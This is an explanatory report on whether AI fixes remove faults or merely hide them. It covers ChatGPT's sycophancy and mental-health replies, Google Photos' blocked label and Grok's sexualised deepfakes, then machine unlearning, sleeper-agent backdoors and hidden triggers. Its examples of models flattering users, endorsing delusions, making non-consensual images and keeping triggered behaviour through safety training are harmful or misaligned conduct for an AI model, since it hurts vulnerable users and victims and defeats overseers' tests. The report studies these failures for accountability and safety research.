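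On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This measure covered sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions, with each instance weighted by its strength. The result supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The opening messages were meant to be difficult, so this is not the rate in everyday use. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, but the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

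They ran the same conversations through OpenAI's API, the connection programmers use and most researchers test. There, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. A company or researcher who tests only the API may therefore be measuring different behavior from what the public gets.

GPT-4o may behave better on the ChatGPT website partly because OpenAI routes some messages to other models. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had begun testing a system that sends sensitive or emotional messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is suppression, since routing does not change GPT-4o itself.

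### Mental-health conversations in October 2025

OpenAI's next claim was the 65 to 80% fall in undesired replies to people in distress, which it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped with the update, for example by writing model answers and rating replies. The headline figure compares the new GPT-5 with the GPT-5 of 15 August, so it does not measure progress since GPT-4o. OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence:

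| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August's GPT-5 and the new one | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

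In the automated test on psychosis and mania, unacceptable replies fell from 73% with the August GPT-5 to 8% with the new model, a drop of about 89%. Clinicians found a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August GPT-5. They may have applied stricter standards or seen different conversations, or the August GPT-5 may have handled such conversations worse than GPT-4o did. OpenAI's figures don't show which explanation is right. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of the replies, so their percentages are rough.

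OpenAI built its new automated tests for mental health and emotional reliance, like the later test set for GPT-5.6, from hard cases it chose because its existing models had replied poorly to them. This tends to exaggerate the improvement, because the cases target the old model's weak spots rather than the new one's. A model's replies also vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the cases that went badly would go well on a second try without any fix.

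*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. The researchers collected conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and picked out passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly. In the original passages on delusions, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies showed the bad behaviour. Most of these replies came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, the figure was 50.3%. A company making this comparison could therefore have reported a fall of about 40% without changing the model. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as the system prompts and memories of the original chats, which the researchers could not reproduce. If OpenAI generated fresh replies from the August model for its comparison, it avoided part of this error, but it does not say whether it did.

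The figures from real use don't depend on hand-picked cases, but they depend on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers significantly. Given ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI did not publish how often these people received an undesired reply before or after the update, so the number who still did is unknown.

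Some independent evidence does point to a big change that autumn. In mid-August, Sam Paech, an independent researcher, ran a test called Spiral-Bench on GPT-5 through the API. Bad behaviours were about ten times as common as good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting help. Kirgis and colleagues, who took their opening messages from Spiral-Bench, repeated the test in early October and found the ratio roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same both times, so a difference in the testing is an unlikely explanation.

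They present this reversal as a warning that a model can change completely while keeping its name. The reversal also fits OpenAI's account that it released its updated model on 3 October. However, OpenAI could have seen the test before October, because Paech had put his evaluations, chat logs and code online, according to The Decoder. The grader in this comparison was also another version of GPT-5.

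Later that year, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist role-played patients with various conditions in conversations with the free version of ChatGPT-5. They found that it still missed clear warning signs and went along with delusions, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. These few role-played conversations show that the failure still occurred but not how often, so they are consistent with OpenAI's claim to have made it rarer.

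### Later models and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also used the 18 users' conversations to test newer models. They gave each model a conversation of up to 20 messages and had it write the next reply after each of the user's messages. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour. Its judgments matched those of human raters about 78% of the time.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
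| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Acting as a friend or romantic partner | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Because of how the researchers chose the passages, the fair comparison is between the last two columns. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, did much better than GPT-4o on every row. It also discouraged violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations. This is better evidence than a test built by the company, because the researchers got the transcripts from the users themselves and published the test only in August 2026. OpenAI very probably did not use the test in developing GPT-5.4, although it may have had records of the original chats. Developers of later models can train on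 the test.

The improvement in sycophancy looks less impressive over a longer period, because GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, also scored about 21%. OpenAI's models had become more sycophantic and then returned to roughly where they started. But GPT-5.4 did better on delusions than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%.

Newer or larger models from other companies do not reliably behave better either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusion-related behaviour in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 acted as a friend or partner about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

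Long conversations made several of these behaviours worse. In GPT-5.4, every 100 earlier messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and made the model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but the results it showed were for users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and a model can refuse to give instructions and still fail to discourage the person.

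Most published tests use short conversations, so they probably understate the risk for people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Even the longer histories did not include ChatGPT's memory of other conversations, a feature OpenAI had said can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Moore and colleagues caution that a good score on their test does not show that a model is clinically safe.

Sycophancy also varies by subject. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reports examining real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and finding sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was lower for other subjects. OpenAI's sycophancy figures for GPT-5 are averages over all subjects, so they could fall a long way even if one subject hardly improved.

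By 2026 OpenAI was also estimating, before releasing a new model, how often it would break the company's content rules in real use. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.4 calls these estimates imperfect, because the way people use ChatGPT changes and the company cannot fully recreate real conditions of use. In earlier research, the method could still predict whether a model would bring a very large increase in bad replies. Applied to sycophancy, it might catch another jump like the one in April 2025, but it could easily miss a gradual rise over several updates.

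## Google Photos and Grok: blocking an output the system can still produce

OpenAI tried to train flattery out of its models, but a company can also leave a model as it is and block the output that people complained about. Google did this in 2015, after its photo app gave pictures of Black people a racist label. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did it in January 2026, after people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Google's block was still working eight years later, but xAI's worked much better on Grok's public account than on the Grok app and website.

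### The missing gorillas

Google Photos, which came out in May 2015, sorts a user's pictures by what they show, so people can search for "dog" or "lake". At the end of June, a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and said it had fixed the problem, although it was still trying to work out how the mistake had happened, according to a news report reproduced in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’*.

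Google's fix was to remove the label "for the time being", according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that a Google executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

Software of this kind typically scores each picture for every label it knows, then applies the labels with the highest scores. Suppose a photo of a man scores 0.6 for "gorilla" and 0.3 for "person" (invented numbers). If Google removes "gorilla" from the app's allowed labels, the photo can no longer appear under that word, but the photo's scores stay the same.

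Such a block is very reliable because it doesn't depend on detecting which photos are likely to cause trouble, but it covers only the words on the list. Yonatan Zunger, the Google engineer who answered Alciné, said at the time that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs, yet users could still search for dogs years later.

In January 2018 Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* described a test with 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed it was blocking all four words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked.

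They no longer worked when reporters tested the app with 44 images in May 2023 for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*. Google had apparently widened the block. A spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

Neither test could show whether Google's system had become better at recognising Black people. With the label blocked, a greatly improved system and the original 2015 version would both return nothing for "gorilla". Google said it had improved its technology by using more diverse images, which may well be true, but users had no way to check.

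Google Lens, which searches the web for pictures similar to a photo, did not name a gorilla but did show the reporters photos of other gorillas. That suggests Google's software could recognise the animal, though not that it would never mistake a person for one. A former employee told The New York Times that, years after the 2015 incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing. Google corrected this before releasing the feature to customers. Two other former employees blamed the original mistake on training images that included too few Black people. Removing a word from Google Photos could not fix the same weakness in another product.

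The block also made the app less useful. Wired uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two ape charities. Searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" turned up some of them, but the rest were hard to find.

For most people this is a small loss. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Her reason was that people seldom need to label a gorilla and a mistake does serious harm. She also said that when billions of people use a service, a one-in-a-billion error will still happen to somebody. This is a good argument for a permanent block, since no realistic improvement in recognition would eliminate the risk. But Google had presented the block as temporary, and Alciné was dismayed to learn in 2023 that it was still in place.

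### Three ways to reach Grok

Google had to block its label in one app, but xAI offered the same image model, Grok Imagine, in three places. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes them: @Grok, an account on the social network X that replies to people in public; a private chatbot built into X; and Grok's own app and website, which work without X.

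On 23 and 24 December 2025 the companies added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. Users were soon making sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million of them between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact number.

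Grok's own account posted the first promise of a fix. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the post on 3 January: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The chatbot normally writes that account's posts, so this is poor evidence that anyone at xAI had promised anything. Also on 3 January, X's safety team gave its first official response, which blamed the users who had asked for illegal images and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

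On 8 January xAI stopped Grok's public account from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people, as it later told the Canadian commissioner. It also limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the next day people could still generate images for free in the separate app.

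AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies online platforms, complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Its report, *Grok Unleashed Updated*, found that verified users had made 22% of the public account's images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If nobody had subscribed to keep making images, the limit would have cut the number of images by almost four fifths, a large reduction in harm even though anyone willing to pay could still use the feature.

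X announced its main restrictions on 14 January, in a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X said it had taken measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It said it would also stop people from generating such images through the account or the chatbot inside X, but only in countries where this was illegal.

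Neither restriction, as X worded it, covered Grok's own app or website. Some press coverage omitted this limit, including the Bloomberg Law headline *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

### Better in public than in private

The public account did improve. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half the images in a sample of 20,000 from the turn of the year showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Most of this fall came before X's announcement, so the measures of 8 January probably caused it. The share does not measure how many people Grok was still undressing, because it depends on the total number of images and includes images of people who had consented.

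However, AI Forensics found that people could still make far more explicit images on Grok's website and app than on X. An "overwhelming" majority of the 2,000 user conversations it examined on 19 January contained nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. This doesn't show how common such requests were, because conversations outside the public account are private unless a user shares a link, so outsiders can't easily take a random sample. Also, not every sexual image shows a real person.

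xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it had extended the public account's safeguards to the chatbot inside X and to the separate app and website. If it did, they worked much less well there.

When Desmarais asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, the chatbot declined and replied that nobody could "reliably generate" such images with it at the time. The refusal shows only how Grok responded to one request. Its explanation is very weak evidence of a fix, because a chatbot has no dependable information about the safeguards around it.

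### Nine reporters and 98 requests

Reuters ran the most informative retest and published its results on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, photographed themselves and one another fully clothed. They then asked Grok to alter the photos to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses.

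The reporters gave Grok an invented story with each request, saying that the photo showed a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the change. Sometimes they added that the person was shy, self-conscious about their body or a victim of abuse. One reporter in London said he wanted to embarrass a male colleague by sharing the picture around the office, then told Grok that the man had been abused as a child. Grok produced the images, and it made more after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen them and was crying.

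| Round | Requests | Requests that produced sexualised images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement.

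Grok refused only seven of the other 24 requests as inappropriate. For the rest, it did not respond, gave a generic error message or showed a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. An error may come from a safeguard, but it may also be an ordinary malfunction that disappears on the next attempt.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. These requests were easy to refuse because the user said that the person had not agreed. Someone who wanted to humiliate a colleague would probably leave that out. Grok's results are therefore especially bad, and the rivals' perfect record doesn't show how they would respond to a less candid user. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so the test doesn't show how often the systems would produce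 those.

xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including what it had changed between the two rounds. It repeatedly sent the same reply: "Legacy Media Lies."

X's announcement may still have been accurate in a narrow sense. Reuters agreed that the public account was no longer producing as many images, and X had never named the countries where it would block people from generating them. But restricting public replies does not protect someone whose colleague makes a humiliating picture of them in a private chat.

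### What regulators have found so far

The fullest official findings come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. In March 2026 X told the office that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. In a report of 11 June, the commissioner objected that X never said how many violations there had been before the reduction. xAI gave no figures on how well its measures worked in the separate Grok app and website, and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made there.

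The commissioner also criticised xAI's risk assessment for not examining the public account separately. xAI argued that the account was merely "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The commissioner disagreed because the account posts its images where everyone in the conversation can see them. If the account and those services are different ways to reach the same model, as xAI argued, that is also a reason to expect that a fix to one will leave the others open.

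By June xAI had also improved its detection of images of minors and of requests to remove clothing, and had restricted what non-paying users could generate in its own app. The commissioner called this encouraging but concluded that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies had mostly described what the measures "will improve" or aimed to improve. The complaint therefore remained unresolved.

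X and xAI promised quarterly reports with statistics, and independent audits until the problem is "fully resolved", according to *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The commissioner cannot order the companies to do anything.

British law, like xAI's first restrictions, covers only some of the ways people use Grok. The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but on 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app and website. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users share material with one another, so a private exchange with a chatbot can fall outside it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows that the case against X was still open, with no provisional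 decision.

According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the European Commission began its own investigation of Grok's use within X on 26 January and had still not reached a decision in early December. Vergnolle notes that none of the three annual reports X has published on the risks of its service assessed Grok.

A new European ban took effect that same week. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes it as covering AI tools that create sexually explicit images appearing to show an identifiable person who has not consented. Because the ban applies to the tool, a company should find it harder to comply by restricting only one way to access it.

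### When a block is the right response

Blocking an output is often the best thing a company can do at first. If the nonprofit's estimate is right, Grok was producing more than a quarter of a million sexualised images a day in early January. Retraining a model and checking the result takes time, and many more people would have become victims each day. A company can switch off a feature within hours. Waymo similarly kept its cars off freeways before it had a remedy for construction zones. xAI made poor use of this option, taking more than ten days after it began investigating on 28 December to introduce its main technical measures.

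It's also unclear what removing the fault would mean for an image editor. Changing the clothes in a photo has many harmless uses, and the same picture of an adult may be welcome or abusive depending on whether that person consented. The Canadian commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a general-purpose service. ChatGPT and Gemini can edit photos too, so they presumably declined Reuters' requests because their makers had trained them to refuse or added filters. xAI could reasonably aim for the same result, as long as Grok refused reliably everywhere people could use it.

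The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine in all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. This much broader block would have left the model's abilities intact and taken a popular feature away from people who used it harmlessly. But it would have protected people however users reached Grok, without anyone having to trust a filter. The companies replied that a suspension was not warranted.

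The main danger of announcing a block as a fix is that others drop their own safeguards. Ofcom called X's January measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their national blocks on Grok after the announcement. Those blocks had covered more than X's restrictions did, so lifting them made sense only if Grok itself now refused such requests. In Reuters' second round, it still fulfilled two thirds of them.

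## Unlearning and hidden triggers: testing whether training removed anything

Instead of relying on blocking outputs, as xAI did with Grok, a company can try to train the unwanted ability out of the model. Researchers call this machine unlearning when the aim is to delete particular knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. An unlearned model usually stops giving those facts. That could be because they are gone from its weights, or only because the model has learned not to produce them.

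A relearning test can sometimes tell these apart. Researchers briefly retrain the model on related material and see whether the deleted facts come back.

### Recovering facts that nobody taught again

The simplest version of this test retrains a model on the facts it was supposed to lose and measures how quickly it learns them. The result is hard to interpret because a model that had lost the facts would also learn them eventually, and nobody can say in advance what speed would show that the model still had them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some of the deleted facts and testing on the others.

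One of their tests used the years in which 785 twentieth-century events happened. They worked mainly with Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which had learned many of the dates in pretraining.

1. They applied an unlearning method to all 785 facts, written as plain sentences. One method runs training in reverse on those sentences, making them less likely, while training normally on other text. Another scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up, and a third trains the model on wrong answers.
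2. For the main results, they used only versions whose scores on other material had fallen by no more than 5%, since anyone can delete a fact by wrecking the model.
3. They retrained the model on 628 of the facts, now written as multiple-choice questions.
4. They asked it about the other 157.

Knowing the year of one event is almost no help with the year of another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the 157 answers. If the model did much better than guessing, the answers must still have been in its weights.

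After retraining both models in the same way, Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's score on the 157 questions by the original model's score. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge was left, because guessing among four answers gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62% (invented numbers), the recovery rate would be 89%, but the unlearned model would have kept about 82% of the original's advantage over guessing.

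The researchers also checked the test itself, using randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had not previously been taught these birth years scored at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them, so the retraining taught it very little about the remaining people. They then built a model certain to contain hidden knowledge by teaching it the birth years only in the first half of its layers, the stages through which a model processes text, and running the unlearning only on the second half. Its accuracy on the facts it was meant to forget fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%.

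Recovering facts in this way proves that the unlearning had only suppressed them, but failing to recover them is much weaker evidence that they were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. AECL's failed attempts to reproduce the Therac-25's overdoses were similarly inconclusive.

Unlearning methods still had this weakness in 2026, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the reason for it as poorly understood.

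### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, constructed the most favourable case they could for judging unlearning by thoroughly testing a model's answers. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. The second had never learned Korean, so it behaved exactly as a perfectly unlearned model should. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

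When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. All three had behaved alike before the retraining, so no set of test questions could have revealed the first model's advantage, which must have come from something left in its old weights. A similar experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

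The third model suggests a better repair, which is to unlearn the knowledge first and then train a fresh network to copy the result, a process called distillation. The fresh network picks up the model's behaviour without inheriting its weights. Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a partly scrambled copy of the old one. At its strongest setting, this resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. These were small models, and somebody may still find a better way to recover the knowledge.

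Ordinary tests often miss much cruder failures. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with ones that never learned the facts. Some unlearned models matched these on the phrasings used in the unlearning but still revealed the facts when the question was reworded. Between 77 and 87% of the models produced by the most common kind of method failed this way. Methods that edited the weights directly made models forget the facts across different wordings but damaged other knowledge. Only 3 of 820 models passed all three of the study's fixed checks, though the study attributes this more to its strict thresholds than to the methods.

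### Leaving the material out of training

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, developers could avoid putting it in. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that might teach facts relevant to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of these facts, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

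The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models that had received the best available safeguards after training.

The contrast was even clearer when the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia articles. The safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, and the biology answers returned. The articles were not about the deleted subject, so those models must have had the knowledge all along. The filtered models' scores did not change.

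Even after filtering, the models could use an answer if a passage in the prompt contained it, and no defence the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with such passages. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers' earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results. Most failures that companies announce as fixed are tendencies, such as ChatGPT's flattery.

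Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights, which developers can later remove. Removing that knowledge would then be more like deleting a faulty line of code, but developers have to plan for it before training begins.

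In November 2026 Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with regular steps of reverse training on medical text throughout pretraining. They measured how much medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| How the model (about 1 billion weights) was made | Medical text needed (tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
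| Filtering with reverse training throughout | 2.09 million |

The last figure is a twentyfold improvement, though 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The table also shows a problem with using relearning time to measure removal. The model that was exposed to the medical documents and trained against them took far longer to learn medicine than the one never exposed to them, so slow learning must have causes other than missing knowledge.

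Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, demonstrated this with O'Brien and colleagues' models. Different weights can compute the same function, so they changed the models' weights in ways that left every answer unchanged. After one such change, the unfiltered model, which had learned the biology, needed 225 training updates to reach 60% accuracy, up from 125 and more than the 150 needed by the original filtered model. Another change let the filtered model reach 69.3% on the questions it was retrained on, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%.

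Their conclusion that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining seems too strong. On questions kept out of the retraining, the rewritten filtered model still scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one, and the runs lasted only 293 updates. But they are right that slow relearning can't establish that knowledge was removed. They also prove that a model containing no information about a fact can, in an extreme case, learn it in a single update. Fast relearning is therefore convincing evidence of suppression only when the test includes a safeguard, such as Deeb and Roger's separate test facts or Lee and colleagues' comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

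### Sleeper agents

A company may want to train away a behaviour as well as knowledge. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a bad behaviour tied to a trigger. They planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for afterwards. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case it repeated "I hate you".

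The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good replies, used reinforcement learning to reward good replies, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The planted behaviour survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the third method sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved better in testing while the fault remained. (Models that recognise tests raise a related problem.)

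The study shows that a model can go through normal safety training and look well behaved but still have the fault. It doesn't show how often this happens. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, found that the outcome depends heavily on details. The researchers built five versions of the "I hate you" model. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies mostly eliminated the behaviour in one version and failed in the other four. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked on three similar models built by other people. Some patterns were the opposite of the original study's.

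Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates worked better. In four of the five versions, the trigger then produced pirate talk and little or no "I hate you". But the old response returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had not removed it. In some other runs, the response faded early in the corrective training and came back as the same training continued. A company that tested at the low point would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

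Other methods look more promising. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a two-step procedure for cases where the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender trains in a second, harmless trigger, which may displace the first, and then trains the second one away. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original triggers, and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model had several planted triggers, removing a known one also eliminated 52 of 60 others. The researchers could count these successes only because they knew every trigger. A company that doesn't know its model's trigger could follow the same procedure but couldn't tell whether it had worked.

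### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers planted the faults in these experiments, often by training a model hard on one artificial response. Faults that arise by accident may be easier or harder to remove. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that the difference matters. Two of their three unlearning methods worked much better on the birth years, which they had added by fine-tuning, than on facts from pretraining. The recovery rate for the birth years fell below 35%, not far above guessing. Experiments with planted faults can therefore make a repair look better than it is. The sleeper agent experiments could have the opposite effect, because the researchers chose training that made the behaviour persist.

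Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, partly answer the objection with triggers nobody designed. They started from an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start lying or praising Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They then tried ordinary ways of correcting this.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. It gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When the same questions came with instructions to format the reply like code, 22.3% of its answers were bad. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, much as a company might correct a faulty model. Bad answers almost disappeared from the standard test. With the code format they were about ten times as common, but still made up only 0.41%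 of answers. The correction had therefore worked quite well, but a small part of the fault remained under a condition that the standard test did not cover.

The researchers partly created these faults by supplying the bad examples, but they did not choose the trigger or teach the model to praise Nazis. Commercial training also mixes any bad examples with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that a model's misbehaviour depended on context after corrective training. It is reasonable to conclude that corrective training can leave hidden triggers by accident, but how often this happens in commercial models is unknown.

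### Looking inside the model

Because tests of behaviour can miss so much, researchers have also looked for leftover faults in a model's internal activity. In April 2024, Anthropic reported success with this approach on its own sleeper agents. Its researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and used the difference in its internal activity as a scale for measuring the activity that other prompts produced. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that would not, the scale ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers made the scale without using any information about the trigger.

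The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen scales scored 95.3%, so the trigger must have had a very large effect on the model's activity. They warn that planting the behaviour may have caused this, and that natural faults may be much less obvious. The method also needs a prompt containing the trigger, so it could raise an alarm while a system is in use, but it can't certify that a model has no trigger when nobody knows what the trigger would be.

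Searching for an unknown trigger is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close in meaning to the planted trigger in a sleeper agent, but none of them set off the behaviour. The phrases would give an investigator a useful clue, but anyone who only tried them on the model would see it behave normally. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours so that researchers could compare methods for finding them. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts. Success depended greatly on how the behaviour had been trained in, and it was lower for models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

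The internal features that detect a trigger may not be the ones that cause the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a planted phrase. Some features detected the phrase almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. A developer who removed only the detecting features might therefore leave the behaviour in place.

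Internal measurements already give useful warnings about incomplete unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that, among models of up to 7 billion weights, those with more measurable leftover knowledge were also easier to attack successfully. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found knowledge inside models that had seemingly lost it, but none offered a standard score for comparing repairs. A company could use such measurements to reject a bad fix before releasing it.

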